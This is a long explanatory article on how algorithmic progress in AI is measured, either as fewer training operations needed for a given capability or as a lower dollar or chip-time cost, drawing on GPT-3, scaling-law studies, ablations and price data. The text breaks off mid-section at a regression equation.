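# Two meanings of algorithmic progress: loss per operation and cost per unit of capability

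## What a training run is measured in: operations, chip-hours and dollars

In artificial intelligence, algorithmic progress usually means reaching a given level of capability with fewer resources through better methods rather than more or better chips. If a new program for GPUs, the chips developers use to train most AI models, halves the cost of training a model without changing the results, is that algorithmic progress?

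Whether the new program counts as algorithmic progress depends on which resource one counts. The research group Epoch AI describes progress in AI software as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, thanks to better algorithms or data, and notes that people commonly call this algorithmic progress. Compute can be measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars. The new program halves the chip-hours and dollars but leaves the number of operations unchanged, because the model still goes through the same additions and multiplications. A short equation connects the three units.

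### Loss and operations

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters step by step so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, which is text the developers kept out of training, so a lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard version, cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all tokens. A model's loss is 2.30 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, and 1.61 if it gives each one in five. A single loss figure means little because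 it depends on the test text and on how the developers split it into tokens, but the losses of two models can be compared if both use the same text and tokens. A given loss can therefore serve as a capability level, a fixed standard for comparing training methods, as can a given score on a benchmark test.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate of these operations per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Many papers write "FLOPS" for both the count and the rate, which often causes confusion.

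Nobody has to count a training run's operations one by one. Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from the structure of the model. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. It costs about twice as much, because, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, training must compute one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the model's intermediate values, and each set takes about as much work as a forward pass. Two plus four is six:

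training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule holds for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. It omits some of the operations in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and the number of omitted operations grows with the length of the text. Other ways of counting give different totals for long texts and for sparse models. For GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the omitted operations are only about 1.4% of the total by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

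### Peak rate, number format and utilization

The operation count does not depend on the chip used. The same 3.14 × 10^23 operations could run on a thousand old chips or a hundred new ones. To convert operations to chip time, we use the chip's peak rate, the highest number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists.

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, which determines how many bits represent each number. Shorter formats are less precise and usually run faster. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, cite the manufacturer's data sheet for Nvidia's A100, which lists a peak of 312 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 156 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers in the chip's fast matrix mode. Developers commonly mix formats within a run, using shorter formats for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where rounding errors would do harm.

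Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for the next piece of work. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves, usually measured as model FLOP utilization, or MFU. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) defines MFU as the observed throughput divided by the throughput the hardware would reach at peak rate with no memory or communication overhead. To compute it, Enskat and Wiesner multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then divide by the chip's peak for the number format in use.

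Because a chip's peak rate depends on the number format, measured utilization can fall even when training speeds up. If a run moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on a chip whose peak is twice as high for the shorter format, and training becomes one and a half times as fast, utilization falls by a quarter. Chip time depends on the product of peak rate and utilization.

MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which is the fraction of time the chip is doing anything at all, however little arithmetic that involves. Enskat and Wiesner trained small models on six kinds of GPU and found that with the smallest batches of data, MFU was around 1%, while the tools showed 40–55% utilization on Nvidia chips and 100% on an AMD one.

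### Kernels and compilers

Much of the gap between a GPU's peak and actual speed comes from software. A kernel is a small program that does one piece of arithmetic on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers can write a kernel for the same arithmetic in many ways, some much faster than others.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a slowdown in training a large language model. One kernel, used for routine rescaling, occupied so much of each chip that the kernels for passing data between chips had to wait. The engineers replaced it with another kernel that does the same rescaling, and each training step took 10% less time.

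A compiler automates part of this work. It translates researchers' code into instructions for the chip, and it can fuse several small steps into a single kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. The Beam engineers used a compiler, torch.compile, for this purpose.

### Chip-hours and the cost equation

A chip-hour (or GPU-hour) is one chip in use for one hour. The total for a run adds up the time across all devices (*Search From the Start*, 2026), so sixteen chips running for twenty hours use 320 chip-hours. This total measures how long the run occupies hardware. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reports about 10,347 GPU-hours as the resources the study consumed, but compares its models using separate estimates of operations. Hours on different types of chip are not equivalent either. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*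 (2026) warns against directly comparing its GPU-hours across model sizes, because the smaller models ran on A100s and the largest on the newer H100s.

Now the pieces fit together. Let F be the number of operations that a training method needs to reach the chosen capability level, R the chip's peak rate in the chosen number format, u the utilization, and p the price of chip time. A chip delivers R × u useful operations per second. Dividing F by that rate gives the chip time, and multiplying by the price gives the bill:

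cost = F × 1/(R × u) × p

When R is in operations per second, the chip time is in chip-seconds, and 3,600 chip-seconds make a chip-hour. The equation covers only chip time, so salaries, data and failed experiments are extra.

GPT-3's original training run took 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). That is 10,000 × 14.8 × 24, or about 3.55 million chip-hours. Each V100 has a peak rate of 125 TFLOP/s, so the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. Training required 3.14 × 10^23, so utilization was just under 20%. Each chip averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s, which matches the measured rate in the paper.

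The price is harder to determine. At $2 per chip-hour, a round number used for illustration and not an estimate of what OpenAI paid, the run would cost $7.1 million. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change to GPT-3's run | Operations | Chip-hours | Bill at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.55 million | $7.1 million |
| Better kernels double u | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.78 million | $3.55 million |
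| A shorter number format, or a faster chip at the same rent, doubles R | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.78 million | $3.55 million |
| A better learning method halves F | 1.57 × 10^23 | 1.78 million | $3.55 million |
| The price of chip time halves, to $1 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.55 million | $3.55 million |

Four quite different events produce the same bill. Only one of them shows up in the count of operations.

Utilization is the factor that outsiders most often get wrong, because they have to guess it. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated GPT-3's chip time by assuming the chips ran at peak speed, and got about 28,000 chip-days, or 671,000 chip-hours, which is less than a fifth of the real figure. Later estimates are more careful but still assume a utilization. *BYOD* (2026) assumes 40% when it converts operations into GPU-hours, then checks the method against a model named LLaDA. The calculation gives about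 77,500 GPU-hours, but LLaDA's developers had reported 130,000, which implies a utilization of 24%. Forty percent is possible, though, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% for its own fairly small runs.

An error in the assumed utilization also changes the estimated cost in dollars. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000, again assuming 40% utilization. At GPT-3's 20%, the cost would double. Chip-hour prices vary at least as widely as utilization. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model that took about 22,500 chip-hours to train on RTX 5090s, a consumer GPU, within a budget of $5,090, or at most 23 cents per chip-hour.

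The equation can also be used to calculate F from the number of chips a developer used, how long they ran and their utilization. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists this hardware-based method alongside the parameter-based one, which calculates F as 6 × parameters × tokens.

### When the factors move separately

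In practice, changing one factor often changes another. Patterson and colleagues compare two equally accurate translation models, the standard Transformer and the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by an automated search. On the same eight GPUs, the variant needed 36% fewer operations, but training time fell only 9%, from 3.5 days to 3.2, because u fell along with F. The chips ran the variant less efficiently, at 4.7 TFLOP/s instead of 6.7. Moving the standard Transformer to eight of Google's TPU v2 chips, with no change in the operations, cut the time from 3.5 days to 0.81.

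Comparing Beam with GPT-3 shows how training hardware changed over six years. Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than GPT-3 took. Beam is a sparse model that uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, some ten times GPT-3's total. The difference comes from the GB300's peak rate of 2,250 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, eighteen times the V100's. Utilization was no better than GPT-3's. Reflection AI reports 21% in steady running and 18% when the average includes slow restarts after hardware failures. Utilization was about 13% averaged over every chip-hour in the 21.9 days, including time lost to failures and time when the cluster did other work.

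*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats operations and time as separate goals. It has AI agents improve a small training program and scores them on nine targets, including operations per training token and the time to reach a required model quality. The agents run a separate search for each target, and the best program for one may not be the best for another.

A learning method, which includes the model design, training procedure and choice of data, changes F. Its effect on the number of operations doesn't depend on who owns the chips. Systems software, such as the new GPU program in the opening question, changes u through kernels, compilers and the scheduling of work across chips. It also changes R when it moves the arithmetic to a shorter number format that the chip already supports. Systems software can also influence model design. Reflection AI chose the size of one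 dimension of Beam's attention layers partly because more of the available kernels supported it, after experiments showed no loss of quality. The chip industry changes R by building faster chips, and p by making chip time cheaper to buy or rent.

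## The first meaning: fewer operations to reach the same loss

In its first meaning, algorithmic progress is a fall in F, the number of operations a training method needs to reach a chosen capability level. One method has higher learning efficiency than another if it reaches the same loss, or the same benchmark score, with fewer operations. The comparison does not depend on chips, prices or running time.

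### The leftward shift and effective compute

Picture a graph with training operations on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, and capability on the vertical axis. Training the same kind of model with more and more operations traces a rising curve. A better method has its own curve further to the left, because it reaches each capability level with fewer operations. Epoch AI defines software progress as this leftward shift. At a given capability level, its size is:

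gain in learning efficiency = F of the old method / F of the new method

Suppose the old method needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0 and the new one needs 2 × 10^24. The gain is 4. A developer can now train an equally good model with a quarter of the operations, or spend the full 8 × 10^24 on the new method and get a better model. Matching that better model with the old method would take 4 × 8 × 10^24, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the effective compute of the developer's run:

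effective compute = training operations × gain in learning efficiency

If the developer also triples the number of operations, effective compute rises to 9.6 × 10^25. The unit is always an operation of the old method, so the figure means little without a reference method or year.

The example also applies a gain measured at a loss of 2.0 to a model with a lower loss, which is correct only if the two curves are parallel. Most published estimates assume that they are.

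### Why a faster kernel scores zero

The GPU program from the opening question leaves F unchanged, so its gain is F/F = 1, or zero doublings of learning efficiency. The program returns the same numbers as the one it replaces, so each training step adjusts the parameters exactly as before, and the model needs just as many steps to reach the target loss.

The developer may well use the saved chip time for a longer run. Effective compute then rises because the run uses more operations, which moves the model further along the same curve.

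### AlexNet-level accuracy, 2012 to 2019

Computer scientists have long judged sorting algorithms by the number of operations they need to produce a correctly sorted list. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, applied this approach to machine learning. Researchers in the field usually reported progress as record scores, regardless of the computation used. Hernandez and Brown instead measured how many operations it took to reach a fixed score.

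Hernandez and Brown took their fixed score from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs the network took to match AlexNet. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, AlexNet needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days, or about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 0.069, or about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. That is 44 times fewer operations, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

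| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per epoch as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer epochs to reach the same performance that it used fewer operations in total.

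The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls the size of each parameter adjustment often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on its final accuracy. Rates also differed between tasks. In English-to-French translation, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times fewer operations.

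Hernandez and Brown considered measuring progress in dollars, since institutions ultimately care about money. They chose operations because they wanted to isolate algorithmic gains, and dollar figures also reflect faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better utilization. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training to a somewhat higher ImageNet accuracy had fallen by a factor of 184, while by their own count the operations needed to reach that accuracy had fallen by a factor of 10.

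Their count leaves out better kernels, higher utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, and they list these omissions among the reasons why 44 might be an underestimate. They don't claim that kernels are irrelevant to algorithmic progress.

The study also contains an early estimate of effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the operations used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and learning efficiency grew 25-fold by the AlexNet measure, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown call this part of the paper speculative. The estimate applies a gain measured on small image classifiers to the largest systems of 2018, such as game-playing programs. OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since the same amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012.

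### An eight-month halving time for language models

The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They mostly relied on published results instead of retraining old models. They gathered over 400 models from 2012 to 2023, with losses on three standard collections of text, from about 200 papers and some evaluations of their own. About 231 of the models had enough information to use.

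The difficulty is that newer models are usually larger as well as better designed. To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If effective parameters double every two years, for example, a billion parameters in 2020 lower the loss as much as two billion did in 2018. They used the fit to estimate how fast the effective values grow.

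Because training takes about 6 × N × D operations, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. With doubling times T(N) and T(D):

1/T(compute) = 1/T(N) + 1/T(D)

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. These inputs are only an illustration, but Ho and colleagues also found that the operations needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

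Even so, Epoch AI, in its summary, attributes only 5–40% of the improvement in performance to better algorithms, and 60–95% to more compute and data. It estimates that the introduction of the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead, and those with more compute may also have better methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI reports that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

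The paper's introduction also shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention, a faster kernel for the attention step, among the field's innovations. But they calculate compute from the number of parameters and tokens, and a faster kernel changes neither.

### Newer estimates, from 1 to 60 times a year

Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models over longer periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate a single capability number for each model.

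They then relate this number to training operations:

capability = k × ln(operations) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in scale, so differences in their capability should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

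That central figure depends heavily on k. The original LLaMA family alone gives 5 times a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Using the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

Aaron Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match a capability level falls once some model has reached it, a narrower quantity, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any model before them. The median of these lines falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average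 with subjective weights gives about 60. Scher expected a factor of around 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Only a handful of models determine each line, and the results can be absurd. At one score, the fitted line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year.

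Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the original training compute. Published compute figures typically omit the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation shifts the curve left only up to the level that a larger model has already reached, so a developer who wants to go beyond that level can't count on the same multiplier. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and compute spent on other models could distort that relationship.

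Some estimates agree more closely, but they may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that give halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They include a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a calculation from falling prices. The price-based estimate is about how efficiently finished models run, while the other two are about training efficiency.

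Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess, which he said might change from one day to the next, was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that can, for example, turn a text predictor into a model that reasons before it answers.

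He first doubts the data, because many developers do not publish their training compute and almost none publish what they spend on post-training. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work, which would make progress look faster than it is. He still thinks a gain of "several times per year" is likely, because different methods and individual cases support it. For example, the small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

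But at a rate of 10 times per year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Anson Ho suggests that some improvements may save more at larger scales, and that much of the gain may come from better data. Both explanations affect what a rate of learning efficiency means.

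### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the eight-month figure. They estimated that it implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. If that gain came from a long series of inventions, removing them one at a time should show how much each contributed.

This kind of experiment is called an ablation. The researchers took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, retuned the size of the training steps and measured how many more operations the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components made little difference:

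| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied to intermediate values | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling values before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, an older rule | 1.87 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

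Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate the original 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate effects would give 3.43 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. An old component performs badly among parts designed for its successor, so an ablation that reverts only that component exaggerates the value of its replacement.

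Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers relied on earlier studies for these. They estimate that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, contribute a factor of 2 at most. In total, they could explain a factor of less than 100 at small scale, far short of 22,000.

The researchers then compared whole designs across a range of sizes. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, on the same web text. To reach a loss of 5.3, a modern transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP, and an LSTM needs 6.3 times as many. To reach a loss of 4.4, the transformer needs about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the LSTM needs 26 times as many. Switching from the same LSTM design to the same transformer design therefore gives about four times the gain at the lower loss.

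The fitted curves explain why. For both designs, loss falls toward a floor of about 1.9 as operations F increase:

loss = 1.9 + A/F^α

The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of operations shows that the gain grows in proportion to the transformer's operations raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's operations multiplies the gain by roughly 2.4, so the curves on the graph of operations and capability spread apart instead of running parallel.

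Another gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide operations between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into more parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, how many times more operations the older advice would require to reach the same loss. The factor stays below 10 over most of the range they consider, but at large scales it rises with compute.

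Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the scale they use for notable models in 2025, and get a total gain over an LSTM of 21,400. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, and everything else only about 2.5. For 2023, the total is 6,930, about a third of the 22,000 they set out to explain. According to their summary for the ICML 2026 conference, innovations that depend on scale account for close to 90% of the 2023 gain, measured in logarithms.

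The result at 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated from experiments that stopped below 10^18, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTMs, whose runs went up to only about 10^17. Even the 26-fold figure relies partly on extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer at that point. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP, and perhaps nobody has searched hard enough for settings that would make large LSTMs work well.

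The researchers tested how much the estimated gain depends on the difference between the two exponents. In this analysis, the central estimate for 2023 is 3,360. Changing the difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Holding the other constant in the equation fixed instead gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The size of the gain at large scale is very uncertain, but the finding that it grows with scale is better supported, because the transformer's curve is visibly steeper within the range of the experiments.

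If the finding holds, measured learning efficiency can rise without any new invention. Frontier developers have increased their training compute about 4.2-fold a year, and a transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows as the same design is trained with more compute. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large sparse transformers gains about 63% a year in learning efficiency relative to LSTMs. It gains nothing relative to ordinary dense transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2. Both rates are correct, since effective compute depends on the reference chosen.

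### Gains that come from data

Better training data also reduces the number of operations a model needs, so it counts toward learning efficiency even if the model and the training procedure stay the same. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to better data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, add large amounts of text written by other models and choose material that resembles the tasks they care about. Developers' spending on data fits this account. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

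A 2026 experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models from scratch using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss would have been unfair to models trained on different text.

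At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the operations needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut them by a factor of 3.7. Updating both cut them by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the product of the two separate gains. The experimenters nevertheless found that the benefits of better text and better recipes were mostly independent. In a set of runs at about a third of that scale, adding one effect for the text to another for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

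The annual gain is well below the 2.8 in the 2024 study, and the experiment's small scale may explain part of the difference. Data might also account for a smaller share of the gain at the frontier than it did here. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. Large models need so much text that heavy filtering would force them to repeat the same material many times. Some improvements to model design, on the other hand, help only in large models or with long texts.

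The experiment covers only public text, mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. It doesn't test synthetic data, which could add to the gain but also makes the operations harder to count. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, the small model's F usually leaves out the operations used to train the large model and write the text, so some of the apparent saving is work the large model did earlier.

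The rate also depends on the test, because models are trained on different data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, a newer model trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 is far better on benchmarks, but Millidge expects that Llama 2 would probably do better on knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people want that skill, but a loss measured on such posts would still be a valid capability level, and by that standard the newer method might show no progress. So even when progress means only fewer operations, its rate depends on the test, the amount of compute and the older method chosen for comparison.

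## The second meaning: less money or chip time for the same capability

In its second meaning, algorithmic progress is a fall in the cost of reaching a given capability level, whatever the cause. One run has higher cost efficiency than another if it reaches the same loss, or the same benchmark score, for less money. Some people count chip time instead of money. The cost equation turns the gain between an old run and a new one into a product of three ratios:

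gain in cost efficiency = (old F / new F) × (new R × new u) / (old R × old u) × (old p / new p)

The first ratio is the gain in learning efficiency, the second is the gain in useful operations per second from each chip, and the third is the fall in the price of chip time, but a bill shows only the product of all three.

### Three ways to halve a bill

Suppose a model needs 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0. The developer rents chips with a peak rate of 1,000 TFLOP/s, runs them at 20% utilization and pays $2 per chip-hour. Each chip delivers 200 TFLOP/s, so the run takes 1 million chip-hours and costs $2 million.

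As with GPT-3's run, different kinds of changes could each halve the cost, in this case to $1 million. A better rule for adjusting the parameters could halve the number of operations, better kernels could double utilization to 40%, or a glut of chips could halve the rental price to $1.

Only the first change affects how much the model learns per operation. It is also the easiest to share, because other developers can use the better rule on any chips they have. The kernels help developers with the same kind of chip, and the low rent helps whoever can get it while it lasts. Together, the three changes would cut the bill to $250,000, raising cost efficiency 8-fold and learning efficiency 2-fold.

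### The narrow version and the broad one

The narrow version of the second meaning is delivery efficiency, the number of useful operations that software gets out of a given chip per hour. In the example, it starts at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per chip-hour. The better kernels double it, but the better learning rule and the lower rent don't change it. Because the chip stays the same, only software can raise delivery efficiency, either by increasing utilization or by doing the arithmetic in a shorter number format.

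The broad version is the total number of dollars per capability level, so it includes learning methods, software, chips and rents.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls most of what the narrow version covers "optimizations". For example, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants gained 9% in 2024 just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library they used.

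The narrow version holds the chip fixed, which matters because engineers do much of this work just to maintain utilization. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% utilization and then buys more of them. The connections between the chips become a bottleneck, utilization drops to 40%, and the engineers get it back to 60%. They have raised delivery efficiency on the larger cluster by half, but a comparison of this year's utilization with last year's shows no progress. This example comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which guesses that optimizations on a fixed setup could gain perhaps 20-fold over a hasty first version, and still 3-fold many months later. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so these gains can't compound forever.

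### Dollars, chip-hours, days and energy

The size of a gain depends heavily on the unit. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at about $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives these figures, from which the reductions follow:

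| Unit | GPT-2 | nanochat | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from start to finish | 168 | 3 | 56-fold |
| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24 | 224-fold |
| Dollars | about 43,000 | 73 | about 590-fold |

Elapsed training time depends on how many chips run at once, and nanochat used a quarter as many. Doubling the number of chips can nearly halve the training time without saving any chip-hours. OpenAI notes that faster training speeds up research, but treats speed as a measure of how well the work spreads over many chips.

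A count of chip-hours leaves out the rental price of the chips, and it falls when chips get faster, even if the method is no more efficient. The cost in dollars also includes the fall in rental price, from $8 to about $3 per chip-hour.

The energy a training run uses is the number of operations divided by the number the chips perform per joule. More efficient chips reduce it, whatever they cost to rent. According to Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the number of operations that leading chips perform per joule has doubled every two years. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP in the example would take at least 143 megawatt-hours. A real run would use more, because chips also draw power while they wait for data.

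None of these units shows how much of nanochat's saving came from better learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting the roughly 600-fold fall in cost into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimizations and 8-fold from better data. The better algorithms and data would together make learning about 40 times more efficient. The split is a rough guess, chosen to multiply to the right total, and nobody has tested it.

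### Extracting an algorithmic rate from prices

Developers seldom publish what they pay for training, but they publish what they charge customers to run their models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to derive a rate of algorithmic progress from these prices. Hans Gundlach also led the search for the individual innovations behind the eight-month halving time.

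The researchers collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and used the cheapest provider for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). Multiplying tokens by prices gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. If a model's price changed, the new price became a separate data point, so GPQA-Diamond has 138 points from 93 models.

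Pricing a whole benchmark rather than a single token matters because newer models often reason at length before they answer, so their answers may cost more even if their tokens are cheaper. This is one reason the researchers found slower price falls than an earlier Epoch AI analysis of token prices, which estimated falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

For each benchmark, they then fitted an equation:

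log(price of the benchmark) = β0 + β1 × (transformed score) + β2 × time

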